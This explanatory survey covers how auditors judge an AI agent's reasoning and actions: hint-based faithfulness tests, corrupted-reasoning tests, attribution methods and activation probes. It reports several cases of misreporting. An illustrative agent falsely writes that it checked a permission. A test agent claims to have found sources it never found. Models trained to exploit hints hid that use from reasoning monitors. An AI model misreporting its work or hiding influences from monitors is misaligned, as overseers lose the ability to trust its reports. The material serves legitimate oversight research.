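faithfulness rate = influenced and acknowledged / influenced

In the evacuation, the office could take 200 residents who left and rerun their turns with an added line: "The retired firefighter next door is staying at home." If 50 of them now stay and 35 of those 50 mention the neighbour, the rate is 35/50 = 70%. The other 150 don't count because the added line didn't change what they did.

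The models in Young's study produced 10,276 influenced answers, and the judge found an acknowledgment in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not have consistently higher rates. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B have the same number of parameters, but their rates were 81.0% and 56.3%.

The kind of hint also made a large difference. When the prompt claimed to reveal an answer key obtained through unauthorised access, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of influenced cases. When the prompt claimed that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation, the figure was 35.5%. The lower figure is worrying for agents because their prompts often contain notes about their earlier actions. Resident 417's note about a false alarm isn't quite the same as a claim about the model's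 earlier choice, but its absence from the reasoning is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

These percentages depend heavily on the method used to judge the cases. Young's second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For hints about the professor, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. Young did not have people label the cases, so there is no independent standard for judging which method is more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice the figure that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a changed model and a looser definition of acknowledgment may account for the gap. A rate from one study should therefore not serve as a general estimate of how far to trust a model.

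The test also checks only whether the reasoning mentions a hint that a researcher planted, but an auditor usually wants to know about factors that nobody planted. Even when the reasoning mentions the hint, the rest of it may not be faithful.

### Reasoning that never reaches the answer

A log that keeps only the model's final answer will miss many of these acknowledgments of the hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the thinking text and the final answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". The 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer come from the same experiment, with slightly different filtering.

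| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its thinking text but not in its answer in 93.0% of cases. The rate was lowest for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, at 19.6%.

The size of this gap is uncertain. Thinking text often runs to thousands of tokens, and the search terms include ordinary words such as "source" and "consistent", so some matches probably have nothing to do with the hint. The answers may also omit the hint simply because the prompt asked only for a choice among four options. Young suspects that the gap is a by-product of training rather than deliberate deception. Either way, an auditor who reads only the answer can miss an influence that is explicit in the thinking text.

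### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

To explain why an agent acted, a logged chain of thought must acknowledge what influenced the model and also affect what the model does next. Lanham and colleagues tested the second requirement in 2023 by cutting short, corrupting and paraphrasing the reasoning of Claude models, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

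In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) use a stricter version of the test. They take a question that the model answered correctly, change one step of its reasoning, delete everything after that step and make the model continue from there, so it has no separate turn to start the question over.

Suppose the original reasoning was "2 buses make 3 trips each, so there are 6 trips. Each trip carries 50 people, so 300 people get out." The researcher changes the 6 to a 7 and deletes the second sentence. The model might continue in three ways:

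- It ignores the error and writes "6 × 50 = 300".
- It corrects the error by writing "Wait, 2 × 3 is 6", and again arrives at 300.
- It follows the error and writes "7 × 50 = 350".

Only a continuation that follows the error shows directly that the written step determined the answer. Jia and Mu measured how often this happened with Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT on three sets of questions:

| Questions | Accuracy without tampering | Continuations that followed the error |
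|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model followed the corrupted step more often when the questions were harder for it. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers at first changed numbers and operators only in the mathematics set and used false statements in the other two. They therefore ran the missing combinations, and difficulty mattered far more than the type of change. False statements misled the model in 6.5% of the school mathematics cases, while changed numbers misled it in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard.

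Two human annotators checked 500 continuations and always agreed on whether the model had followed the error. Their labels matched the automatic ones in 96.2% of cases. The split between ignoring an error and correcting it was much less stable, with the share classed as ignoring it ranging from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the judging model's instructions. The main result is therefore based on how often the model followed the error.

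If the answer doesn't change after the tampering, that doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning, because it may have detected the error and still used the rest of the text. Jia and Mu acknowledge that the test also doesn't show whether the text reports the model's internal computation. They measure only whether the text constrains what follows.

For Resident 417, the office could replace the first sentence with "My sister has already left town", delete the rest and let the model continue from there. If the resident leaves in most reruns, changing the text can change the decision. If the resident still stays, the sister may not matter to the decision, or the new sentence may have had no effect because it contradicts note 88, which says that she plans to visit.

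### Changing the factor that the reasoning called decisive

An auditor can avoid that contradiction by changing the prompt instead of the reasoning. Resident 417's explanation implies that the resident would be more likely to leave without the planned visit. To test this, the office can remove note 88, keep everything else the same and rerun the turn.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a general way to describe this check. They treat a model's description of its own behaviour as one response and its behaviour on other inputs as further responses, then score whether they fit together. In a simple version of their scoring,

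φ = 1[R → S] − 1

Here R is the statement that two inputs are related in a certain way, and S that their outputs are related as they should be. The bracket equals 1 when "if R, then S" is true and 0 when it is false. A consistent pair therefore scores 0 and an inconsistent pair scores −1. For the resident, R is "the second prompt is the first without note 88", and S is "the first run ends in staying and the second in leaving".

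One pair of runs isn't enough, because the model's choices vary from run to run. If the resident stays in 12 of 20 reruns with the note and 11 of 20 without it, the stated reason seems to have had little effect. If removing the persona's line about official alerts cuts the number to 3 of 20, low trust in those alerts is a better explanation. Feature attribution extends this idea to many parts of the input.

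If either the sister's visit or low trust could keep the resident at home on its own, removing one changes little even if both are real reasons. The office would have to remove each one separately and then both together.

Pres and colleagues propose training models to pass such checks. Training could change either the description or the behaviour so that the two match, and either change would help an auditor. They argue for this approach but don't establish how often the explanations of today's agents would pass.

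### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Even when some of the reasoning affects the result, a reader has to find the part that does. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step by its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The state s is the prompt and the reasoning so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model will reach its original final answer if it continues from s. Q(s, a) is the same probability after adding a. To estimate each probability, the researchers let the model continue 50 times from the same point and count how often it reaches that answer.

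Resident 417's reasoning could give these results:

| Text so far | Continuations that end in staying | Advantage of the latest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 30 of 50 (0.60) | – |
| "My sister said she would come by this afternoon." | 31 of 50 (0.62) | 0.02 |
| "If I leave now, she will find the house empty." | 47 of 50 (0.94) | 0.32 |
| "I will wait." | 50 of 50 (1.00) | 0.06 |

In this run, the sentence about the empty house made staying almost certain. Removing the note could still make little difference, as it did earlier, because the model may reach the same decision another way without it. The advantage describes only this run, so finding out whether the resident would probably have stayed anyway requires changing the prompt.

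Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that its advantage is above 0.1 or below −0.1. In small Qwen3 models working on mathematics problems, consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of all steps for the smallest model with thinking mode off. They were also hard to recognise. In one response, a step that proposed rechecking the problem setup had no effect, but a similar later step that questioned the position of a point raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

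The researchers then asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. The best of these judges reached a ninth of the highest score possible given the uncertainty in the measurements. Training helped more on responses with a wrong final answer, where the judges reached about half the achievable score, than on responses with a correct answer, where they reached only 10% to 20%. An obvious mistake is probably easier to spot than the step that solved a problem. The study did not test human readers, so it doesn't show how well the official would do, but it gives little reason to trust an impression of which sentence was decisive.

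Another of their experiments connects this with the hint test. A small Qwen3 model judged 100 everyday moral disputes, with and without a cue that suggested a verdict. The share of responses with at least one consequential step was 58% without the cue and 15% with it. The model still wrote out its reasoning when given the cue, but in most cases the cue had made the verdict nearly certain before the reasoning began. A chain of thought can mention the cue and still have no effect on the verdict.

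A step with no advantage may still be logically necessary. If a model is certain to work out part of a calculation correctly, writing that part down doesn't change the expected result, even though the answer depends on that part.

### When imperfect reasoning is still useful

The hint experiments use questions that a model can often answer without writing anything down. But Du and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues (2025) and by the research organisation METR that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. For example, a model that has to track twenty intermediate results may need to write them down, and an observer can then read them.

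The 2026 results on difficulty mostly support this. Gemma followed corrupted steps more often on hard questions, and Jia and Mu found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Du and colleagues found a consequential step in nearly all responses to the hardest mathematics problems, but in fewer responses to easy ones. But all these models are small. A version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason followed errors less often at every level of difficulty, and difficulty made less difference. The pattern may therefore be weaker in the reasoning models that many agents now use. Difficulty also depends on the model, so a task that one model must reason through in writing may be easy for its successor.

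Jia and Mu argue that monitoring is difficult on easy tasks because the chain of thought carries little information about the answer, and on hard tasks because an error in the reasoning spreads before anyone can stop it. The problem on hard tasks matters less for an audit, which takes place after the run and only needs to find the error. It also matters less if the software holds each tool call for review, since a monitor can then read the reasoning before the action takes effect.

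Choosing whether to leave home is an easy task in this sense. A model could pick either option without writing out any reasoning, so the evidence on difficulty gives little support to Resident 417's stated reason. An agent that plans bus routes for 1,000 people is more likely to need to write out its steps.

Text that is not fully faithful can still be monitorable. Suppose 100 residents write about waiting for a relative, and 90 of them stay at home. The office could use such sentences to predict where rescuers will find people, even if the real cause is low trust in officials. But the sentences would not help it decide how to make people leave, because arranging lifts for the relatives would achieve little if the residents would have stayed anyway. Young cites Baker and colleagues for the view that unfaithful reasoning can still be highly informative for monitoring.

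Monitorability can also fail. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models for exploiting hints during training, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A monitor that searched the reasoning for this cheating would have missed nearly all of it. After a summer in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argued that AI must not become harder to scrutinise as it becomes more capable.

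### "I checked the permission"

Some statements in a chain of thought describe events, so an auditor can check them against the event log. Suppose the office also runs an agent that opens schools as shelters, and a rule requires it to look up the owner's permission in a register first. At step 14 its reasoning reads "I checked the permission. The school is available", and it then calls open_shelter, but the event log contains no query to the register.

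The statement could still be true, since "checked" could refer to something in the prompt, or the log could be incomplete. The auditor should next look at the agent's full prompt, its earlier steps and the register's own access records.

| What the auditor finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| The prompt at step 14 contains a permission result from step 9 | The sentence may refer to that result. Whether an earlier check is good enough depends on the rule. |
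| The register's records show a query just before the school opened | The check took place and the event log missed it. |
| The event log reliably captures other register queries, and neither it nor the register shows one for this school | The check did not take place. The statement is false and the agent broke the rule. |
| The event log doesn't cover register queries, and the register keeps no records | The auditor can't decide whether the agent complied. |

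The sentence itself does not count as proof of a check in any of these cases. If it did, an agent could satisfy any rule by writing that it had complied. The auditor can still use the sentence to identify which event to look for.

If the statement is false, the auditor still doesn't know why the model wrote it. The model may have had no intention to deceive and simply produced a phrase that often appears at this point in descriptions of careful work. The office can still test whether the sentence affected what the agent did by replacing it with "I have not checked the permission", deleting what follows and letting the model continue several times. If the agent now usually queries the register, the false statement probably caused it to skip the check. If it still opens the school, something else caused the error, and correcting the wording of its reasoning would not make it follow the rule.

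### Watson: inferring reasons that nobody recorded

Some agents use models that act without writing any reasoning, and asking these models to write it can change how they act. In *Watson*, Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which asking models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy by up to 36% on some tasks. They propose using a second agent to infer the reasoning after the action, so that the original agent's behaviour stays the same.

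The second agent, called the surrogate, uses the same model and settings as the original. Watson then works in four stages.

First, the surrogate receives the original prompt and output and writes reasoning that could lead from one to the other. This requires a model trained to fill in missing text in the middle of a passage. With other models, the surrogate receives only the prompt and generates its own reasoning and output, and Watson discards every attempt whose output differs from the original. In the experiments, the surrogate produced at least ten accepted lines of reasoning for each task.

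Watson next estimates which parts of the prompt influenced the original output. It hides one part at a time, runs the original model again and measures how far the probabilities of the output's tokens shift. In the paper's illustration, a model is asked which of several actions is wrong and chooses taking credit for a colleague's work. The line describing that action scores 0.55, while a line about helping a neighbour scores 0.10.

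A judging model then compares each line of reasoning with these scores. It rejects reasoning that neglects the influential parts or dwells on the unimportant ones, and the surrogate writes replacements. Finally, another model summarises what the accepted versions have in common.

The summaries can help a developer. In one case, an agent that repairs software had chosen the wrong file. Watson's output showed a recurring focus on test files, and after a developer added a hint that the fault lay elsewhere, the agent found the right one. In larger trials, researchers gave agents feedback on their first attempt, with or without Watson's reasoning, and let them try again. AutoCodeRover located the fault in 75 of 103 cases with Watson's reasoning and 71 without it. OpenHands located it in 34 of 57 cases with the reasoning and 33 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

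Rombaut and colleagues also compared Watson's output with a model's own written reasoning. They ran Qwen3-8B on 374 exam questions with its thinking mode on, then ran it again with thinking off and used Watson to infer the missing reasoning. The two runs gave the same answer to 307 questions. For 212 of these, or 69.1%, a judging model rated the inferred reasoning equivalent to that from the thinking run. The researchers suggest that Watson's version may be the more accurate one in some of the other 95 cases, since a model's own reasoning can be unfaithful. This is possible, but the comparison can't establish it, because nobody knows the true reasons in either run. Agreement doesn't prove that the inferred reasoning is right either, since the model may produce the same plausible but false explanation twice.

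An inferred reason is weaker evidence than a recorded one because it did not exist when the agent acted. Recorded reasoning was part of the input from which the model produced its action, so it could have caused that action, and an auditor can test this by corrupting the reasoning and checking whether the action changes. The surrogate writes or selects an inferred reason afterward to fit a known result. If Resident 417 had logged no reasoning, Watson would still have found note 88 in the prompt and the message to the sister in the output, and could easily have written the same story about waiting for her.

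The influence scores can rule out only some explanations. For example, they can show that the persona's line about official alerts mattered, but not how the model used it. Several explanations may pass the check, and a summary of their common points can hide their contradictions. Rombaut and colleagues advise treating the result as a sample of possible reasoning, and warn that the judging model can accept bad explanations or reject good ones.

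An office that uses Watson should therefore store its output in a field separate from "model's reply", along with the date and the surrogate's settings. Otherwise a later reader could mistake Watson's reconstruction for something Resident 417 wrote before deciding to stay.

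## What can feature attribution show about an agent's decision?

Watson's influence scores are a simple form of feature attribution. The office can score Resident 417's inputs the same way even if the log contains no chain of thought. But the scores need careful interpretation, because two methods can disagree about which input mattered even when both measure the same model without error.

### Sharing credit between two inputs

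In an invented variant of step 12, Resident 417's prompt contains the note about the false alarm and a message from a neighbour who is staying at home. The office runs the step many times with both texts, with each one alone and with neither. It keeps the rest of the prompt the same and counts how often the resident stays in each case.

| Inputs in the prompt | Probability of staying |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
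| Note only | 0.8 |
| Message only | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Leave-one-out compares the full prompt with the prompt minus one input. Let N be the set of inputs to score, and v(S) the probability of staying when the prompt contains only the inputs in S. The score of input i is

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N \ {i})

where N \ {i} means every input except i. The note scores 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and so does the message. An auditor might conclude that neither had any influence, yet removing both would cut the probability of staying from 0.8 to 0.1.

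The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members, avoids this by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the changes. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), which uses it to weigh the claims in a model's written rationale, gives the formula

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is the change when i joins them. With two inputs there are only two orders:

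| Order | Change from the note | Change from the message |
|---|---|---|
| Note first | 0.7 | 0 |
| Message first | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two values add up to 0.7, the difference in the result between the full prompt and the prompt with neither input. An input that doesn't change the result in any combination gets 0.

Other methods reveal the inputs in a single order, usually the order in which they arrived. This uses only one row of the table, so the input revealed first gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.

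Each of these scores correctly answers a different question. Leave-one-out shows what would happen if the office deleted only the note, which is nothing. The Shapley values reflect the fact that either input can keep the resident at home, but they don't show how the inputs combine. Suppose instead that the resident stays with probability 0.8 when both inputs are present and 0.1 otherwise. Leave-one-out now gives each input 0.7, and the single-order method credits whichever came last, but the Shapley values are still 0.35 each. From those values alone, the office can't tell whether removing one input would be enough to change the decision. It could tell from the four probabilities in the first table, but with ten inputs that table would have 1,024 rows.

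Experiments with language models show the same weakness in leave-one-out. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team in which every agent has an identical clone. Leave-one-out fails there because when one agent is removed, its clone can do the same work. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) examines inputs that should not have affected an agent's choice of action. Many had little effect on their own but a strong one when combined with a legitimate input, such as a policy or the result of a lookup, so testing inputs one at a time can understate their influence.

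*SkillShapley* (2026) tested whether Shapley values are better at finding the parts that matter. It scored the steps in three sets of written instructions for agents, including one for generating offer letters, then deleted the highest-scoring steps and measured how much worse the agents performed. Performance fell fastest when the deleted steps were chosen by Shapley value. All three sets were short enough to try every combination of steps, which is rarely possible with a long agent history.

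In practice, the probabilities are estimates. If the true probability of staying is 0.8 and the office runs the step 100 times, the observed share will usually be between 0.72 and 0.88, so a leave-one-out score of 0.05 could easily be noise. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that some of the guarantees behind Shapley values can fail when a model's output varies from run to run. For example, the scores may not add up to the total if the software generates a new answer each time it needs the same combination. Storing one result per combination makes the sums consistent but doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

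### From words to trajectories

Researchers developed many feature attribution methods for models that make one prediction from one input. Chaduvula and colleagues applied two of them to a program that classifies job advertisements as IT or non-IT. The word "software" pushed the prediction towards IT and "accounting" pushed it away, a result that is easy to read and check. But an agent's prompt can contain thousands of tokens from messages, notes and tool results, so a separate score for each token would be little use to an auditor.

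Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, therefore start with whole components, such as a user's message, a retrieved memory, a tool result or one of the agent's own thoughts. They take a finished run and reveal its components to the model in their original order. After each one, they calculate how probable the agent's recorded action has become:

ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

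gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

Here a is the recorded action, C₁ to Cᵢ are the components revealed so far, and p is the probability the model assigns to the action's text. The temporal gain gᵢ is the change when component i is revealed.

The gain is a difference between log probabilities, so it depends on how many times more probable the action became. If the neighbour's message arrives first and raises the probability of staying from 0.1 to 0.8, its gain is log 8, or about 2.08 with natural logarithms. The false alarm then leaves the probability at 0.8, so its gain is 0. A rise from 0.001 to 0.008 would also give a gain of 2.08, so a component can have a high gain even if the action remains very unlikely.

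Qian and colleagues defend using a single order because agents receive information in sequence, and later steps build on earlier ones. The gain gives the official a reasonable way to find out when the resident's decision formed, but it doesn't show whether a later input would have produced the same decision by itself.

The second stage scores the sentences within the most influential components. For a sentence s, with "context" meaning everything up to the end of its component,

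Drop(s) = log p(a | context) − log p(a | context without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | context)

A high drop suggests that the sentence was necessary, because the action becomes less probable without it. A high hold suggests that the sentence was sufficient, because it supports the action even on its own. The sentence's score is the sum of its drop and hold.

Suppose a component has three sentences, one each about the false alarm, the neighbour's decision and the price of bread. The first two work as in the invented case, and the third has no effect. All three have a drop of 0. The hold is also 0 for the first two, since each gives a probability of 0.8 on its own. For the price of bread, which gives only 0.1 on its own, the hold is log 0.1 − log 0.8, or about −2.08. The hold therefore distinguishes two interchangeable reasons from an irrelevant remark, which leave-one-out cannot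 do.

Adding the two numbers, though, hides whether both reasons are needed or either is enough. If the resident stays only when both reasons are present, each has a drop of 2.08 and a hold of −2.08, and the sum is again 0. An auditor who sees the drop and the hold separately can distinguish the two cases.

### What the method found in eight trajectories

Qian and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a customer-service agent. A customer asks for an update on a delayed parcel, and the agent immediately issues a refund. Nothing crashes and the customer may be delighted, so a tool that looks for errors would not flag the run. They attribute the refund to the agent's memory of earlier refunds that earned high ratings, which outweighed the customer's request. The example illustrates why an auditor might want to explain a successful run, but it isn't part of their test.

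The test has eight trajectories, all produced by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers designed seven of them and took the eighth from a public benchmark. In one, an agent told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component is an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself, and the highest-scoring sentence in that message mentions earning $800.

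In a case closer to an audit, an agent searches for a report, fails to find it, claims to have found "alternative sources" and writes a training manual. The attribution scores point to the user's request, which had already described the report's findings, and not to any search result. This gives an auditor good reason to question the agent's claim, and the auditor can use the event log to confirm that the searches returned nothing useful.

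To measure accuracy, five people marked the sentences in each case most likely to have contributed to the action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had chosen. The top sentence by drop and hold was one of these 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out. These percentages would fit 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, so the difference may come from just two answers. The people's choices also reflect what seems plausible to a reader, so a faithful score could fail this test if the model had responded to something no reader would expect.

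*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger collection of more than 1,300 annotated trajectories, covering harmful actions and refusals as well as ordinary work. A language model helped to write the annotations, and people reviewed them. Each trajectory has one "primary" cause, and some also have a chain of further components that passed information along or set up the action. Having a single primary cause makes methods easier to compare, but it suits some decisions badly. In the invented case, an annotator would have to choose between the note and the message, although either alone would have kept the resident at home.

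### The source depends on the question

Even when one component clearly dominates, it may not explain the part of the action the auditor is asking about. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The policy governing the cancellation comes from a clause in the agent's instructions, while the reservation number comes from the customer's request. A single ranking of components by importance would not show which source explains which part of the action.

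The source of the shelter agent's call to open_shelter also depends on the auditor's question. For one question it is the rule about permissions, and for another it is whichever message first named the school. Liu and colleagues' method therefore takes the question as part of its input and returns the source and the later steps that carried the information to the action.

It uses small open-weight models as stand-ins for the model that acted, whose parameters are often unavailable. The stand-in reads the history and receives a choice between the recorded action and an alternative based on the question. For the reservation number, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that number. The software then calculates how sensitive the choice is to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each token, and gives more weight to tokens related to the question:

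wᵢ = aᵢ × exp(Rᵢ / τ)

The sensitivity is aᵢ, the similarity to the words of the question is Rᵢ, and τ controls how much the similarity counts. This τ is unrelated to the τ that stands for a trajectory. The software combines the token scores for each step of the history, adjusts for length, and ranks the steps. Three stand-ins do this separately. If they agree on the top step, the system accepts it as the source. Otherwise, another small model picks from their top candidates.

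Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, A3Bench, with 1,396 questions about simulated customer-service and office tasks. On the 1,041 questions that they held back for the main test, their system identified the right source 64.5% of the time. The best large commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, managed 60.4% when they gave it the whole history and asked for the source. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (61.2% to 67.8%, and 57.3% to 63.6%), and the averages hide much larger differences between types of question:

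| Question | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

An auditor who wants to know where an address or an account number came from would do better with Claude than with the system. In 73.3% of its mistakes on these questions, the system selects a later mention of the value instead of its origin. In one example, a postcode first appeared in a tool result at step 12, but the system chose step 17, where the agent reused it. The scores measure sensitivity and relevance, not which mention came first.

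The reference answers are also open to dispute. GPT-5.6 drafted the annotations and people checked them, but at least one of two reviewers questioned the source in 246 of the 1,396 cases. Liu and colleagues attribute these to other plausible readings rather than clear mistakes, and settled them by discussion. Without the questioned cases, their system still led the main test overall, by 70.4% to 67.9%, but Claude was slightly ahead when the four question types were weighted equally.

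Liu and colleagues state that their method traces the visible history and does not establish causes inside the acting model. A system scores well on the benchmark by finding where a policy or value entered the record, which a careful reader could also do. This is useful for checking whether an action had a proper basis. But if the shelter agent's instructions contain the permission rule, the method may correctly return that rule as the basis for opening a school even if it had no effect on the agent's choice.

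### Patterns across many runs

A manager may care more about why an agent keeps failing than about any one decision. Chaduvula and colleagues ran an agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks and had GPT-5 review the record of each run without showing it whether the run had succeeded. GPT-5 flagged six kinds of problem. One was inconsistent state tracking, where the agent's information about the task no longer matched the facts, for example because it relied on an outdated booking.

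The agent succeeded in 37.5% of runs when this flag was present and 73.5% when it was absent, a difference of 36 percentage points. Chaduvula and colleagues also report this as a 49% reduction, which is the same difference divided by the higher rate (36 / 73.5 = 0.49). The flag appeared 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones.

The paper's tables give different counts of successful runs. One lists 28 successes and 22 failures. The percentages above correspond to 6 successes among the 16 flagged runs and 25 among the other 34, or 31 successes and 19 failures in total. The difference is unlikely to reverse the main result, but with only 16 flagged runs, a few changed labels would change the percentages noticeably. GPT-5 supplied all the labels, so any mistakes it made would affect every comparison. A second set of 33 web tasks adds little evidence because the agent succeeded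 in only two.

The researchers then trained a small statistical model to predict success from the six flags and applied SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, to its predictions. The most influential flags were failure to follow the user's intent (0.473), inconsistent state tracking (0.422) and incorrect use of tools (0.415). These scores explain the predictions of the small model, which was not given the agent's prompts. They can't show why the agent took a particular action or whether a flagged problem caused a failure. Runs with incorrect tool use in fact succeeded more often than runs without it (70% against 56.7%), perhaps because the agent was attempting more with its tools.

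Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can summarise patterns across runs but can't reliably locate what went wrong in a single run, while reading the trace can. Their experiment supports their claim about attribution for scores based on six flags. It doesn't test methods like that of Qian and colleagues, which score the contents of a single trajectory, so it can't rule out that those would do better.

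### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far score the text that enters a model. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it turns that text into a reply. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared two techniques that use activations with ordinary prompting, using agents running on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

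A probe is a small classifier that looks for one chosen trait in the activations. To build one for risk-taking, the researchers ran many trials of a lottery game, labelled each trial by whether the agent gambled, and fitted a formula that separates the two groups:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For a toy model with two activations, h = (2, 1), w = (0.5, −0.3) and b = 0.1, the score is 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8, which points towards gambling. Fan and colleagues' probes correctly classified 82% of held-out preference trials.

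The same weights can steer the agent. Adding a multiple of w to the activations pushes the model towards the trait, and subtracting it pushes the model away.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing a trait in advance. It is a second neural network trained to convert the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then to reconstruct the original activations from that list. Because so few entries are active at once, each tends to correspond to a recognisable pattern, called a feature. The autoencoder in this study has 65,536 features, which another language model, Claude, labelled based on the text that activates them. Researchers can see which features are active during a decision, raise or lower one, and convert the list back into activations for the model to continue with.

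In the lottery game, an agent chooses between a guaranteed 50 tokens (units of play money) and a 50% chance of a larger prize. A player who cares only about the average payoff would gamble whenever the prize exceeds 100 tokens.

| Intervention | Prize at which agents began to gamble |
|---|---|
| None | About 125 |
| Prompt describing the agent as "barely risky" | No clear change |
| Prompt describing the agent as "slightly risky" | 20 to 25 |
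| Sparse autoencoder, moderate steering | About 75 |
| Sparse autoencoder, stronger steering | 65 to 70 |
| Probe | Any chosen value from about 30 to 200, with an average error of about 2 |

Changing one word in a persona turned the agents from cautious to reckless, which is a concern for anyone who writes personas for an evacuation. The probe gave far finer control, but its advantage depended on the task. In a game about accepting or rejecting a share of money, prompts with worked examples also produced gradual changes. When the agents were thinking of uses for a brick, asking them to reason step by step raised their creativity scores by 1.52 points, while steering with the autoencoder lowered them by 0.23.

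The office could train a probe to distinguish trusting residents from distrustful ones and apply it to Resident 417 at step 12. A high distrust score would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model used it. If the office then reduced the distrust in the activations and the resident usually left, that would show that this part of the model's computation can change the decision. This would be stronger evidence than a line in the persona or a sentence in the chain of thought.

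Even then, the probe may not measure what its name suggests. Fan and colleagues' lottery labels came from the agents' choices, so their probe could be detecting an upcoming choice rather than an underlying attitude to risk. Feature names can also mislead. One of the most active features during the brick task was "The Russian word for brick", which explains little about creativity. Strong steering can also produce nonsense or activate unrelated features. The study examined agents one at a time, so it doesn't show how steering one resident would affect a neighbourhood.

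### Where the scores can mislead

Related inputs distort the division of credit. Suppose the software in the invented case retrieves five copies of the false-alarm note, and any one of the six inputs is enough to keep the resident at home. The Shapley value of the neighbour's message falls from 0.35 to 0.7 / 6, or about 0.12, and the five notes together get about 0.58. The resident behaves as before, but the false alarm now looks five times as important as the neighbour's message. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves that each member of a group of identical solutions to a problem receives an equal Shapley share. Equal shares treat the copies equally, but an auditor still has to decide what counts as a separate input. The office should group the copies before it calculates the scores, and perhaps also include the persona's line about distrusting official alerts in that group, because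 it expresses much the same idea.

Removing text can also create a prompt that would never occur in a real run, and the model may react to the gap itself. Without the evacuation order, Resident 417 has to respond to an event that nobody has announced, and a tool call without its result looks like a fault. A neutral replacement, such as a note about an uneventful day, often makes a fairer comparison, although the choice of replacement then affects the score. The starting point also affects the results. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* compared rankings built up from an empty context with rankings based on deletions from the full prompt and found a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

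Stand-in models add another uncertainty. When Liu and colleagues ran the method that reveals components in order on A3Bench, it ranked the right source first in 25.9% of cases with one small model and in 0.1% with another. They also found that stand-ins that reproduced the acting model's choices more often were not consistently better at finding sources. They take this as support for using stand-ins, since a useful one doesn't have to behave like the acting model. But then success on the benchmark is weak evidence of what influenced the acting model. If Resident 417 ran on a closed model, a score from a small open one would be a lead to test by changing the input and rerunning the closed model.

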